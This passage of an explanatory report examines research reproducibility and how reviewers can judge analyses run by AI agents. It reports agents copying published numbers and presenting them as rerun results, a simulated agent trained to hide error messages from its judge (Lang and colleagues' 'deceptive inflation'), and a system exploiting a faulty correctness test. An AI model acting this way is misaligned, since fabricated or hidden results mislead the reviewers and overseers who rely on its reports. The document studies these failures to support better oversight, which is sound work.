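The teams also read the code and found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding trivial problems such as missing packages. Some errors did not affect the conclusions. The major ones included datasets with large numbers of duplicated observations and a main treatment variable mislabelled for many or all observations. In other papers, the code fitted a different statistical model from the one the article described.

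Many of these errors must be in papers whose results reproduced. Even if every paper in the 15% that failed had a coding error, about 10% of all papers would still have faulty code that returned the published number. Rerunning that code would repeat the mistake, as with Chang's program.

The true share of papers with errors is probably higher than 25%, because only about 30% of the authors had posted both the raw data and the code used to clean it. For the other papers, the teams started from a cleaned dataset and could not see earlier mistakes. They would have missed the error if an AI agent had dropped the wrong patients before fitting its first model.

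In 23 cases, a team rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. Three of the rewrites produced major differences from the published results and ten produced minor ones. Rewriting an analysis takes far longer than running the original script, but it is a much stronger test, because more than half of the rewrites revealed differences.

Brodeur and colleagues also tested robustness by changing the analysis in ways they considered reasonable. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction. The rate was 64% when the teams changed the sample, for example by excluding outliers, and 45% when they changed how the outcome was measured, which only 96 reanalyses did. The agent in the kidney study varied both the sample and the outcome measure. An estimate can lose significance even if the effect remains. The median reanalysis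 gave an effect 99% as large as the published one, and about 7% reversed its direction.

The published results also suggest that some runs may have been discarded. Across all the papers, the number of test statistics jumps just above the significance threshold, while reanalyses of the same claims show no such jump. Brodeur and colleagues consider this strong evidence of publication bias. The pattern could arise because authors keep the specification that just clears the threshold or because journals reject insignificant findings. It is visible only across many papers, so a reviewer cannot tell from a single p-value of 0.03 whether that paper is affected.

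### Why one study found 53% and the other 85%

Both studies appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Most of the gap between their reproduction rates closes when papers with similar materials are compared, so it need not mean that the studies contradict each other or that social scientists became much more careful after 2018. When SCORE's analysts had both data and code, they reproduced 75% of papers precisely and 88% at least approximately. Nearly all of the 110 newer papers came with cleaned data and code, and 85% of them reproduced.

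The journals' rules probably account for much of the difference in available materials. Data were available for 16% of SCORE's papers in journals with no rules on sharing or checking, and for 87.5% of those in journals that required authors to share data. Among the papers analysts could test, precise reproduction was also more common where the journal required data (about 70%) than where it had no rules (40%). In 2018, only 27% of SCORE's 62 journals required data sharing. All 12 journals in the newer study required it, and most had a data editor who ran the code before publication.

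Reproducibility also varied by field, but the effect of field is hard to separate from the effect of journal rules. SCORE's analysts precisely reproduced about two-thirds of the economics and political science papers they tested, compared with 38% in the other fields combined. But 78% of the economics and political science journals also had at least one rule on sharing or checking by 2018, compared with 7% of the others. Miske and colleagues describe their analysis of journal rules as exploratory, and it cannot show whether the rules made papers more reproducible or whether fields with better habits adopted rules sooner.

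Older papers seem harder to reproduce mainly because their files go missing. SCORE found data more often for recent papers, but among the papers it could test, recent ones were no more likely to reproduce than older ones. In the newer study's 12 journals, the share of articles with a replication folder rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023.

Finally, the newer sample was not random. Teams mostly chose which papers to reproduce, and many picked one because they knew the methods or the work looked quick to reproduce. Only 3.6% chose a paper because they doubted its main results. Brodeur and colleagues say their 85% may be an optimistic upper bound. The SCORE figures are a better guide for a paper picked at random from a journal without rules.

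### Why a failed rerun does not prove an error

Suppose the referee in the kidney study gets the hospital records, follows the methods paragraph and finds p = 0.09. The agent may have made a mistake, the hospital may have updated its records since the agent's analysis, or the referee may have merged duplicates differently because the report did not explain the rule. Miske and colleagues list similar causes: data that differ from the original, a different computing environment, an incomplete description, and errors or impatience by the person doing the rerun.

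One of the teams working with Brodeur reproduced a paper's results, but got noticeably different estimates and significance levels when it used a different version of the same program. For the survey studies, Auspurg's team asked data providers to label every version of their data and keep the old ones, since a rerun on a later release may give different numbers even if the original researchers made no mistakes.

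A team that wants to find fault with a paper can try many alternative specifications and report only those where the effect disappears. The Institute for Replication warns its teams against this because it is selective reporting in the opposite direction. Results also varied with experience. More experienced teams found lower rates of robustness in the 110 papers, which Brodeur and colleagues attribute to their being better at spotting fragile results.

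Asking the original authors resolves many of these cases. The institute sends them each report before publishing it, and about 95% have replied. Roughly two-thirds of the teams said the exchange improved their report, often because the authors explained a variable or supplied missing data. Some disagreement remained for 23% of the articles.

### AI agents that rerun machine-learning papers

Rerunning analyses by hand is slow, but AI agents have made it possible to attempt far more reruns. In July 2026, the company SAI published an audit of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The audit covered the 168 papers chosen for talks that year, the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions. SAI has a commercial interest in the outcome because its business is reviewing research. It used its own tool, SAI Review, and a low success rate makes that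 tool look more necessary.

The tool downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with each claim. SAI completed 105 reruns, close to the number of papers with public code (104). The tool reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 cases and more than 80% in only eight, according to the Chinese news article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026).

These scores reflect both the quality of the papers and the limits of the auditor. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced. When SAI excluded experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, the median rose to 42–50%. It was still low partly because of missing files, broken software dependencies and output that did not match the paper. Four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat their work exactly.

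News coverage made the results sound worse than they were. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports that 58 of 92 papers could not be reproduced. The 92 are the papers with at least five checkable claims. In 34 of them, more than 40% of the claims were reproduced, and the article counts the other 58 as failures. A paper with two of its five claims confirmed would therefore be one that "cannot be reproduced". The article does warn that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud.

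SAI found that one paper's main claimed advantage was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of scores from a judge model, but the published code contained neither that model nor any script that could produce the table. An auditor can discover either problem by inspecting the released files, without paying for a full rerun. SAI estimates that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper at public cloud prices, more than $100,000 each for 17 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

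*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 papers and raised 609 discrepancies in them, mostly incomplete code and mismatches between what the paper described and what the code did. It wrote small tests to support about half of its findings. It located the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. Eleven machine-learning researchers judged 120 of the findings and considered 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial complaints are included. The agent therefore raised few false alarms, but this kind of test can't show how many errors it missed.

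The largest project, ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, relied on volunteers and ran from 15 July to 2 August. It was organised by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. Participants gave a paper to a coding agent and published a logbook of its experiments, and an automated judge scored the logbooks. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 1,221 participants, 6,816 logbooks and 2,226 papers. At least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested in a logbook.

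Some of the problems were real, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding (the filler that brings texts to equal length). Authors confirmed several findings and began to correct their papers.

Other accusations were wrong. The organisers withdrew one claim that a paper's result was incorrect, because the rerun had compared running times in different units. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) cite the case in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* as a warning that auditors can also make mistakes. The error resembles the creatinine error in the kidney study, except that here the auditor made it and the original authors had to answer for it. Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single logbook would have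 made the results look more settled than they were.

Many tests were also much smaller than the original experiments. One logbook from the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* covers a paper whose claims included lower memory use. The agent gave ten maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, an unmodified commercial model, which got 30% of them right. This result was recorded as "directionally consistent with the paper's claim at toy scale", although ten maths answers from an unmodified model are hardly evidence about memory use. The small scale was disclosed in the logbook, and the claims that needed training were marked as inconclusive, but a reader who saw only the verdict would not see these caveats.

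The contest also rewarded particular outcomes. Verified claims earned places on the leaderboard, and Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists a separate award of $500 in computing credits for the best falsification or negative result. Participants had to publish their agent's full trace only if they wanted one of the two special awards, so for most logbooks, a reader who doubts the verdict has to trust the reproducing agent's own report of what it did.

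### Agents that copy the published number

An agent asked to rerun a published analysis can copy the expected number from the paper instead of computing it. Dong and colleagues describe a related problem where a script rebuilds a table from the original authors' saved results without repeating the experiments. The output then matches perfectly, but the rerun has tested little more than the table's formatting.

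*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often AI agents reproduced published results. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In most tasks, the agent has to run the code and report a particular result. The team included only results that were identical when people ran the code three times, so a wrong answer is the agent's fault. The scores therefore measure how well agents perform, not how reproducible social science is. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so.

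The team removed titles and authors' names from the materials. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers. Much of the gap came from untidy materials. Claude Code fixed missing packages and file paths every time, while Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

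On an older benchmark, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on the social science papers when they could see titles and authors. Without that information, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents had been retrieving or inferring some answers instead of computing them.

The researchers then gave the agents the original paper alongside the data and code. In another test, they also told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. The table shows how often the agents recognised the ten impossible tasks.

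| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| The paper as well | 63% | 90% |
| The paper, and an instruction to match it | 70% | 60% |

When the agents failed at these tasks, they tended to present numbers copied from the paper as the results of a rerun. A reviewer who compared the agent's answer with the paper would see a perfect match and might mistake the fabrication for confirmation.

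Each cell has only 30 attempts (ten tasks, each run three times), so Claude Code's 63% means that it got 11 wrong. Its rate was no lower when it was told to match the paper, which suggests that seeing the published numbers was enough to cause the problem. The instruction seems to have made Codex's results considerably worse.

People who commission reruns could easily write such an instruction by accident. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of a journal that asks an agent to "verify that these results reproduce" instead of asking what the code produces. On the full set of tasks, access to the paper raised Claude Code's accuracy by only about one percentage point and Codex's by about three, so a journal would lose little accuracy by withholding the paper until the agent has reported its own numbers.

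## What theory says can be learned from a report alone

A reviewer who has only the report can still reason about how it was produced. A p-value of 0.03 in the kidney study is fairly good evidence if the agent ran one planned analysis, but very weak if it ran 40 and kept the best. The text is the same either way, so the reviewer has to make assumptions about how many analyses the agent tried and what it left out. Probability theory and economics show how much those assumptions matter.

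### How the number of runs changes a p-value

Suppose the drug has no effect on the kidneys. A single planned test then has a 95% chance of giving a p-value above 0.05. If the agent runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them give p-values above 0.05 is 0.95ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 5% for one test, 23% for five, 40% for ten, 64% for 20 and 87% for 40.

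The same reasoning applies to the kidney study's p-value of 0.03. With 40 independent tests of a useless drug, the smallest p-value would be 0.03 or lower 70% of the time. Half the time it would be below about 0.017, so a smallest p-value of 0.03 would be worse than the median result for a useless drug.

The 40 kidney analyses are not independent, because they draw on the same set of patients. If all 40 always gave the same answer, they would amount to one test, and the chance of a false positive would stay at 5%. The actual chance is somewhere between 5% and the chance for 40 independent tests. Swapping one list of adjustments for another may hardly change the result, while analyses of two groups with no patients in common can give unrelated results.

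How likely a significant result is to be true also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand. Suppose 1,000 studies each examine a different suspected side effect, and 100 of those effects are real, so the prior probability is 10%. Each test has 80% power, meaning it detects a real effect 80% of the time. If every study runs one planned test, 80 of the real effects give a significant result, and so do 45 of the 900 that don't exist. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a significant result is true is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

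Now suppose every study runs 40 independent tests and reports the best result. Practically all 100 real effects give at least one significant result, but so do about 784 of the 900 effects that don't exist. Only 100 of the 884 significant results are true, or 11%, so a reviewer who started with a 10% chance that the effect was real has learned almost nothing.

The table repeats the calculation for overlapping tests, assuming that the test statistics are normally distributed and that every pair has the same correlation.

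| Correlation between the 40 tests | Chance of at least one false positive when there is no effect | Chance that a significant result is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 87% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 36% |
| 1 (always the same answer) | 5% | 64% |

The best result from many tests is weak evidence even for a more plausible hypothesis. If the prior probability is 50%, a significant result from one planned test raises it to 94%, but a significant result picked as the best of 40 independent tests raises it only to 53%.

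Reviewers rarely know whether an analyst ran one planned test or searched through many. Suppose half of the 1,000 studies run one planned test and the other half report the best of 40. The first group produces about 62 significant results, of which 64% are true, and the second produces about 442. Across both groups, 18% of the significant results are true. A reviewer who cannot tell the groups apart has to give every significant result an 18% chance of being true. Honest analysts therefore lose credibility because of the others, which gives them a reason to show how they worked.

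A very small p-value can remain meaningful even when it was selected from many tests. If there is no effect, the chance that the best of k tests reaches a given p-value is at most k times that value, however much the tests overlap. For p = 0.0001 and 40 tests, the chance is at most 0.4%, which is still strong evidence. For the kidney study, the bound is 40 × 0.03 = 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

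To use this ceiling, the reviewer needs a believable limit on the number of tests. An agent might run thousands of them overnight. It might instead look at a plot of the data, pick the most promising analysis and run only that one, which leaves no discarded runs to count. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore correct the p-value by replaying the agent rather than counting runs.

### What a judge's approval rewards

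Training shapes the agent's habits, which we have so far treated as fixed. Developers train many AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. These judges often see only some of what happened and must infer the rest, a condition called *partial observability*. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what such judges end up rewarding.

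Their model has five ingredients:

- The state is what is actually the case at each step, and a history is a sequence of states. In the kidney study, the history would include every run and every error.
- The observation is the part of a history that the judge sees. Different histories can produce the same observation.
- The belief, B(s | o), is the probability that the judge gives to history s after seeing observation o.
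- The true return, G(s), is how much history s is really worth to the judge.
- The apparent return is how much it seems to be worth. To calculate it, take every history the judge considers possible, multiply its true return by the judge's belief in it, and add up the results.

Suppose an agent's analysis is sound nine times out of ten. To the judge, sound work is worth +1, a hidden failure −1 and an admitted failure 0. A clean report looks the same whether the work was sound or the agent hid a failure, and the judge believes with probability 0.9 that it was sound. The apparent return of a clean report is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An agent whose analysis has failed scores 0.8 if it hides the failure and 0 if it admits it.

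The judge in this case is not especially gullible. If the agent hides every failure, then exactly nine in ten of its clean reports are sound, just as the judge believes. But compare the two possible policies, or rules for how the agent behaves:

| Policy | Average apparent return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Hide every failure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Admit every failure | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The judge would be better off with the candid agent, but the feedback favours the one that hides problems. A candid agent's clean reports are always sound and deserve a score of 1, but the judge gives them 0.8 because it doesn't know the agent is candid. Scoring clean reports correctly on average is therefore not enough to give agents an incentive to be honest.

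Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, which is 1.8 for a hidden failure (0.8 against −1). The underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return falls short of the true one, which is 0.2 for sound work that the judge doesn't fully trust.

The paper then defines two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to the truly best policy. An agent's policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its average apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. Hiding failures qualifies because it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 0.18 and the average apparent return from 0.72 to 0.80. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

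*Overjustification* occurs when a policy lowers both the average underestimation error and the true return. Suppose the agent can attach a 300-page appendix that fully convinces the judge but takes time to read, which reduces the true return by 0.1. Sound work is worth 0.9 and looks like 0.9 with the appendix, but is worth 1 and looks like 0.8 without it. The judge's feedback therefore favours attaching the appendix. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done properly, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

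Their main theorem covers cases where training on such feedback settles on a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the judge. In every such case, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any history and also on average, the apparent return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The chosen policy looks better than the best one but is worth less, so this difference is larger for the chosen policy. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the best policy.

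Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulated agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the judge's log. The agent loses 5 points for an open failure and 5 plus a penalty r for a hidden one. A judge who sees no error message assigns some probability to a hidden failure. The theory predicts that training will favour hiding whenever this probability is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% if the penalty is 5. The simulated agents switched behaviour at exactly this threshold.

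More suspicion did not always help. In a variant where the installation would probably fail, the agent's best course was to skip it. But a very suspicious judge would take the resulting silence for a hidden failure, so training favoured attempting the installation anyway and logging it in full. Likewise, a reviewer who distrusts every short report may get long ones that describe unnecessary work.

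Training might do better if it accounted for the judge's limited view, but Lang and colleagues prove that this cannot always work. The judge's choices depend only on the average value of the histories that look alike to the judge. In the simple case above, the score of 0.8 came from values of +1 for sound work and −1 for a hidden failure. Values of +0.7 and +1.7 would give the same score, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.7 is also 0.8. A training system that settled on the second pair would wrongly model the judge as preferring hidden failures, and more feedback on reports alone would never correct the error.

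Lang and colleagues use *ambiguity* for the uncertainty about the true returns that remains after the judge's feedback. It consists of every change to the returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that averages to zero under the judge's belief, whatever the judge observes. In some settings no such change exists, so the feedback determines the returns up to a constant. Training that correctly modelled the judge's belief found the best policy in three of four small simulations, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

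The results rest on strong assumptions. A given state always produces the same observation, and the judge has a definite belief about everything that might have happened. The judge prefers whichever option has the higher expected return, with some random error that follows a fixed formula. Training has unlimited comparisons to learn from. Real judges don't fit these assumptions so neatly, and Lang and colleagues expect them to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem is about which behaviour scores best, so it gives no estimate of how often real research agents hide failures.

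Lang and colleagues show that if a judge knows exactly how the agent behaves and applies Bayes's rule correctly, the average apparent return equals the average true return. In the simple case, that judge would give the candid agent's clean reports a full 1. The candid agent would then average 0.9 and the hiding agent 0.8, so feedback would favour candour. Reviewers almost never know an agent this well, and they can learn little about its habits from a single report.

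Occasional full inspections can also reduce the incentive to hide failures, and Lang and colleagues mention mixing them with less demanding partial ones. Suppose the judge opens the complete record behind a random share of clean reports and scores what is there. In the simple case, hiding a failure is no longer worthwhile once that share exceeds 44%. If the penalty for a discovered hidden failure were 8 points instead of 1, inspecting about 9% would be enough.

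### When silence counts as bad news

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The customer doesn't know what other charts the salesman could have shown. A reviewer who reads about one kidney analysis is in much the same position.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued in 1981 that a customer may not need to see the results a seller leaves out. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises this "unraveling" argument for companies that can choose what to publish. The company with the best news publishes it. Investors conclude that the silent companies have worse news, so the company with the second-best news publishes too, and so on.

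Suppose there are 400 research groups in five classes of 80. The chance that a group's result is true is 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10%, depending on its class, and its run log would prove which class it belongs to. If nobody publishes a log, readers give every result the average chance, 50%. The 90% and 70% groups therefore gain by publishing their logs. The remaining groups average 30%, so the 50% groups publish too. That lowers the average of the rest to 20%, so the 30% groups publish. Only the 10% groups have no reason to publish, so readers can infer that any group without a published log is in the 10% class.

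This argument requires that readers know every group has a log, that nobody can forge one and that publishing it has no drawbacks for the group. If it worked in practice, journals would not need to demand run logs, because readers' scepticism would be enough to make groups publish them.

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the first of these requirements. Suppose 100 of the 400 groups, 20 from each class, never kept a log. They are silent because they have nothing to publish, though some of them did excellent work. The 30% and 10% groups that did keep logs, 120 in all, can now withhold them and be mistaken for groups without one. That makes 220 silent groups, whose results have a 34% chance of being true on average, so readers assume 34% for each. The 30% groups gain a little by staying silent and the 10% groups gain a lot, while the 50% groups still publish. Readers can work out that more than half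 of the silent groups are withholding a log, but not which ones.

*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the same idea for company managers. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or knows something bad, so disclosure is only partial.

Discarded runs fit Dye's version better than the original one, because the reader doesn't know whether there are any. An analyst who ran only one test has no discarded runs to show, and an analyst who deleted 39 can also claim to have none. A published log lets the reader tell the two apart only if the reader has reason to believe it is complete.

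A plan filed in advance can restore the unravelling. In Waks and Glocker's example of 24 planned runs and 20 reported ones, a reader who has the plan knows that four are missing and can treat silence about them as bad news. Automatic logging would have a similar effect, because a group cannot easily claim to have no log if readers know that the AI agent it used records every command by default. If only 20 groups lacked a log instead of 100, the 30% groups in the example would publish, and readers would estimate 18% for the groups that stayed silent.

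Some analysts will still keep quiet for innocent reasons. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling is also incomplete when disclosure is costly, as it would be for a hospital group that had to remove patients' details from a log before publishing it. *Silence is Safest* considers another obstacle, that the sender may not know what the audience wants to hear. One referee may see 40 runs as thorough, while another may see them as a hunt for a significant result.

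### Why a mathematical proof is different

A reader of a mathematical proof can largely ignore how many attempts came before it. A complete proof sets out the argument from the assumptions to the conclusion, so the reader can check it without repeating the search that produced it.

Computers can check a proof if someone writes it in a suitable formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

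A statistical test passes 5% of effects that don't exist, so k independent tests of such effects have a 1 − 0.95ᵏ chance of producing at least one false positive, which is 87% for 40 tests. A correct proof checker never passes a proof of a false statement, so the 0.95 becomes 1 and the chance of a false success is zero, however many attempts the AI makes.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted papers by an internal AI model on 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so more than nine in ten led to no published result. The failures on the other problems don't weaken a valid proof, but they would matter if the results were statistical. If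 a hospital tested 4,000 drugs for side effects and published only the 372 significant findings, readers should be very wary, because chance alone could produce about 200 at the 5% significance level.

About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers.

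We can't infer from three quick withdrawals how many errors remain in the other papers without code. Still, a reviewer can check more in even an ordinary written proof than in the kidney report. The faulty sign was in the argument itself, so an expert could find it without seeing the model's failed attempts. A unit error in the kidney report's script, or a discarded run, would not appear in the report.

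Lean code guarantees only the exact statement written in it, so someone has to check that this statement matches the paper's claim. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

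Checking the statement can be hard work, and compiling a large proof can take powerful hardware, but neither requires repeating the AI's search. To understand the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader has to rely on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. It also reports that compiling the Fermat proof ran out of memory and needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

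The checker also has to be correct. If it has a flaw that lets through even a few false proofs, the number of attempts matters again, because a long enough search may find the flaw. Sakana's CUDA system found such a flaw when it produced kernels that exploited a faulty correctness test. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, the small component that decides whether each proof is accepted. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to.

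Lean users guard against these bugs by running the same proof through several separately written checkers. Breitner also built one, con-leche, that is itself formally verified. Mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Some claims in a data analysis can have a certificate of this kind. A reviewer with the hospital records and the script can confirm that running the script on the records gives p = 0.03, and a programmer could in principle prove that the script fits the model described in the methods paragraph. The conclusion that the drug harms the kidneys also depends on whether the records are accurate, whether the patients in the two groups are comparable, and whether the agent chose the analysis before seeing its result.

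## Experiments in which many analysts get the same data

Suppose the hospital group gave its 60,000 records and its question about kidney injury to 50 analysts who worked separately. They would all have the same patients, so any disagreement would have to come from their choices or mistakes, not from luck in who was sampled. A reader of a single report can't see most of those choices or mistakes. The wider the spread of answers in such a "many-analysts" study, the less a reviewer should rely on one analyst's report.

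The spread of results doesn't show which result is right. All 50 analysts could miss that one hospital records creatinine in different units, and so agree on a wrong result.

In the first study of this kind, 29 teams tested whether football referees were biased against darker-skinned players. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recount in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* that the teams used 29 different models and got results ranging from modestly negative to strongly positive. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes another study, in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans and no two teams prepared the scans in the same way.

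### 73 teams and one question about immigration

Breznau and his colleagues gave 73 teams, with 161 researchers in total, the same survey data from many countries and asked them whether more immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. Of the participants, 83% had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. The teams' estimates still ranged from large negative to large positive effects.

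The organisers also coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained, according to an abstract of *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. A methods section listing all the main choices would therefore have given a reviewer little idea of what result to expect.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams were testing several hypotheses, not one. "Immigration" could mean the share of residents born abroad or the yearly flow of migrants, and the survey asked about six kinds of support, from pensions to housing. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021) had made a similar objection to the referee study in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, arguing that its results diverged mainly because the question was unclear.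 In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test.

Engzell's point suggests that a more exact question would narrow the spread. But reviewers often face loose questions. The agent in the kidney study could choose between a seven-day and a 30-day window because nobody had specified one.

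### Did the teams' politics matter?

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the answers to classify 71 of the teams. They counted 31 as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate.

The average estimates differed slightly, in the direction one might expect. They were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means that immigration increased support for social programmes. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (p = 0.008) when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, experience and team size.

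Combinations of five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap. The choices included whether a team measured immigration as a stock or a flow and whether it used every available country. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. The data do not show how the teams arrived at these choices, because nobody recorded the specifications that teams tried and dropped.

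Other participants, who had reviewed each team's design without seeing its results, gave moderate teams the highest average score (0.35, against 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams). Reviewers who see only a description of the methods may therefore notice something unusual in it. However, Borjas and Breznau caution that an unconventional design is not necessarily worse.

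Researchers now dispute whether ideology had any effect. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. After their correction, the effect is no longer statistically significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

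Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found no significant effect in 81 of them, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Each side chose which variations were reasonable, so their dispute is another example of results depending on analysts' choices. The effect of ideology on human analysts' results is uncertain, because only nine teams were anti-immigration and the raw differences were small. But results varied widely across teams whether or not ideology had an effect.

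### Reanalysing 100 published claims

The immigration study covers one unusually open question. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026) ran a broader test as part of SCORE, the programme that also produced Miske and colleagues' reruns. They randomly sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and took one claim from each. At least five analysts independently reanalysed each claim, using the original data and any method they chose. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, according to Goethe University Frankfurt.

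| Outcome | Share of reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect within 0.2 standard deviations of the original | 57% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

Analysts' conclusions varied less than their numerical results, and analysts rarely found an effect in the opposite direction. But when five analysts reanalyze a claim, at least one is more likely to disagree with it than when only one does. Aczel and colleagues report in a preprint that every reanalyst supported the original claim in only 34% of the studies. The preprint's other figures differ slightly from the published ones.

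If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree for about 22% of studies. The observed share is higher, which suggests that some claims hold under almost any reasonable analysis while others depend on the analyst's choices. A reviewer who has only one report can't tell which kind of claim it contains.

### AI agents with opposing beliefs

Experiments with AI agents can answer the question that Borjas and Breznau had to leave open, because researchers can assign each agent's beliefs and log every model it tries. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents analysed four questions on which human researchers disagree.

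| Question | Data | Opposing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for welfare? | About 152,000 survey respondents in many countries | For and against immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | A national health survey of US adults | Coffee is good, coffee is bad |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 US high-school students | Believer and sceptic |
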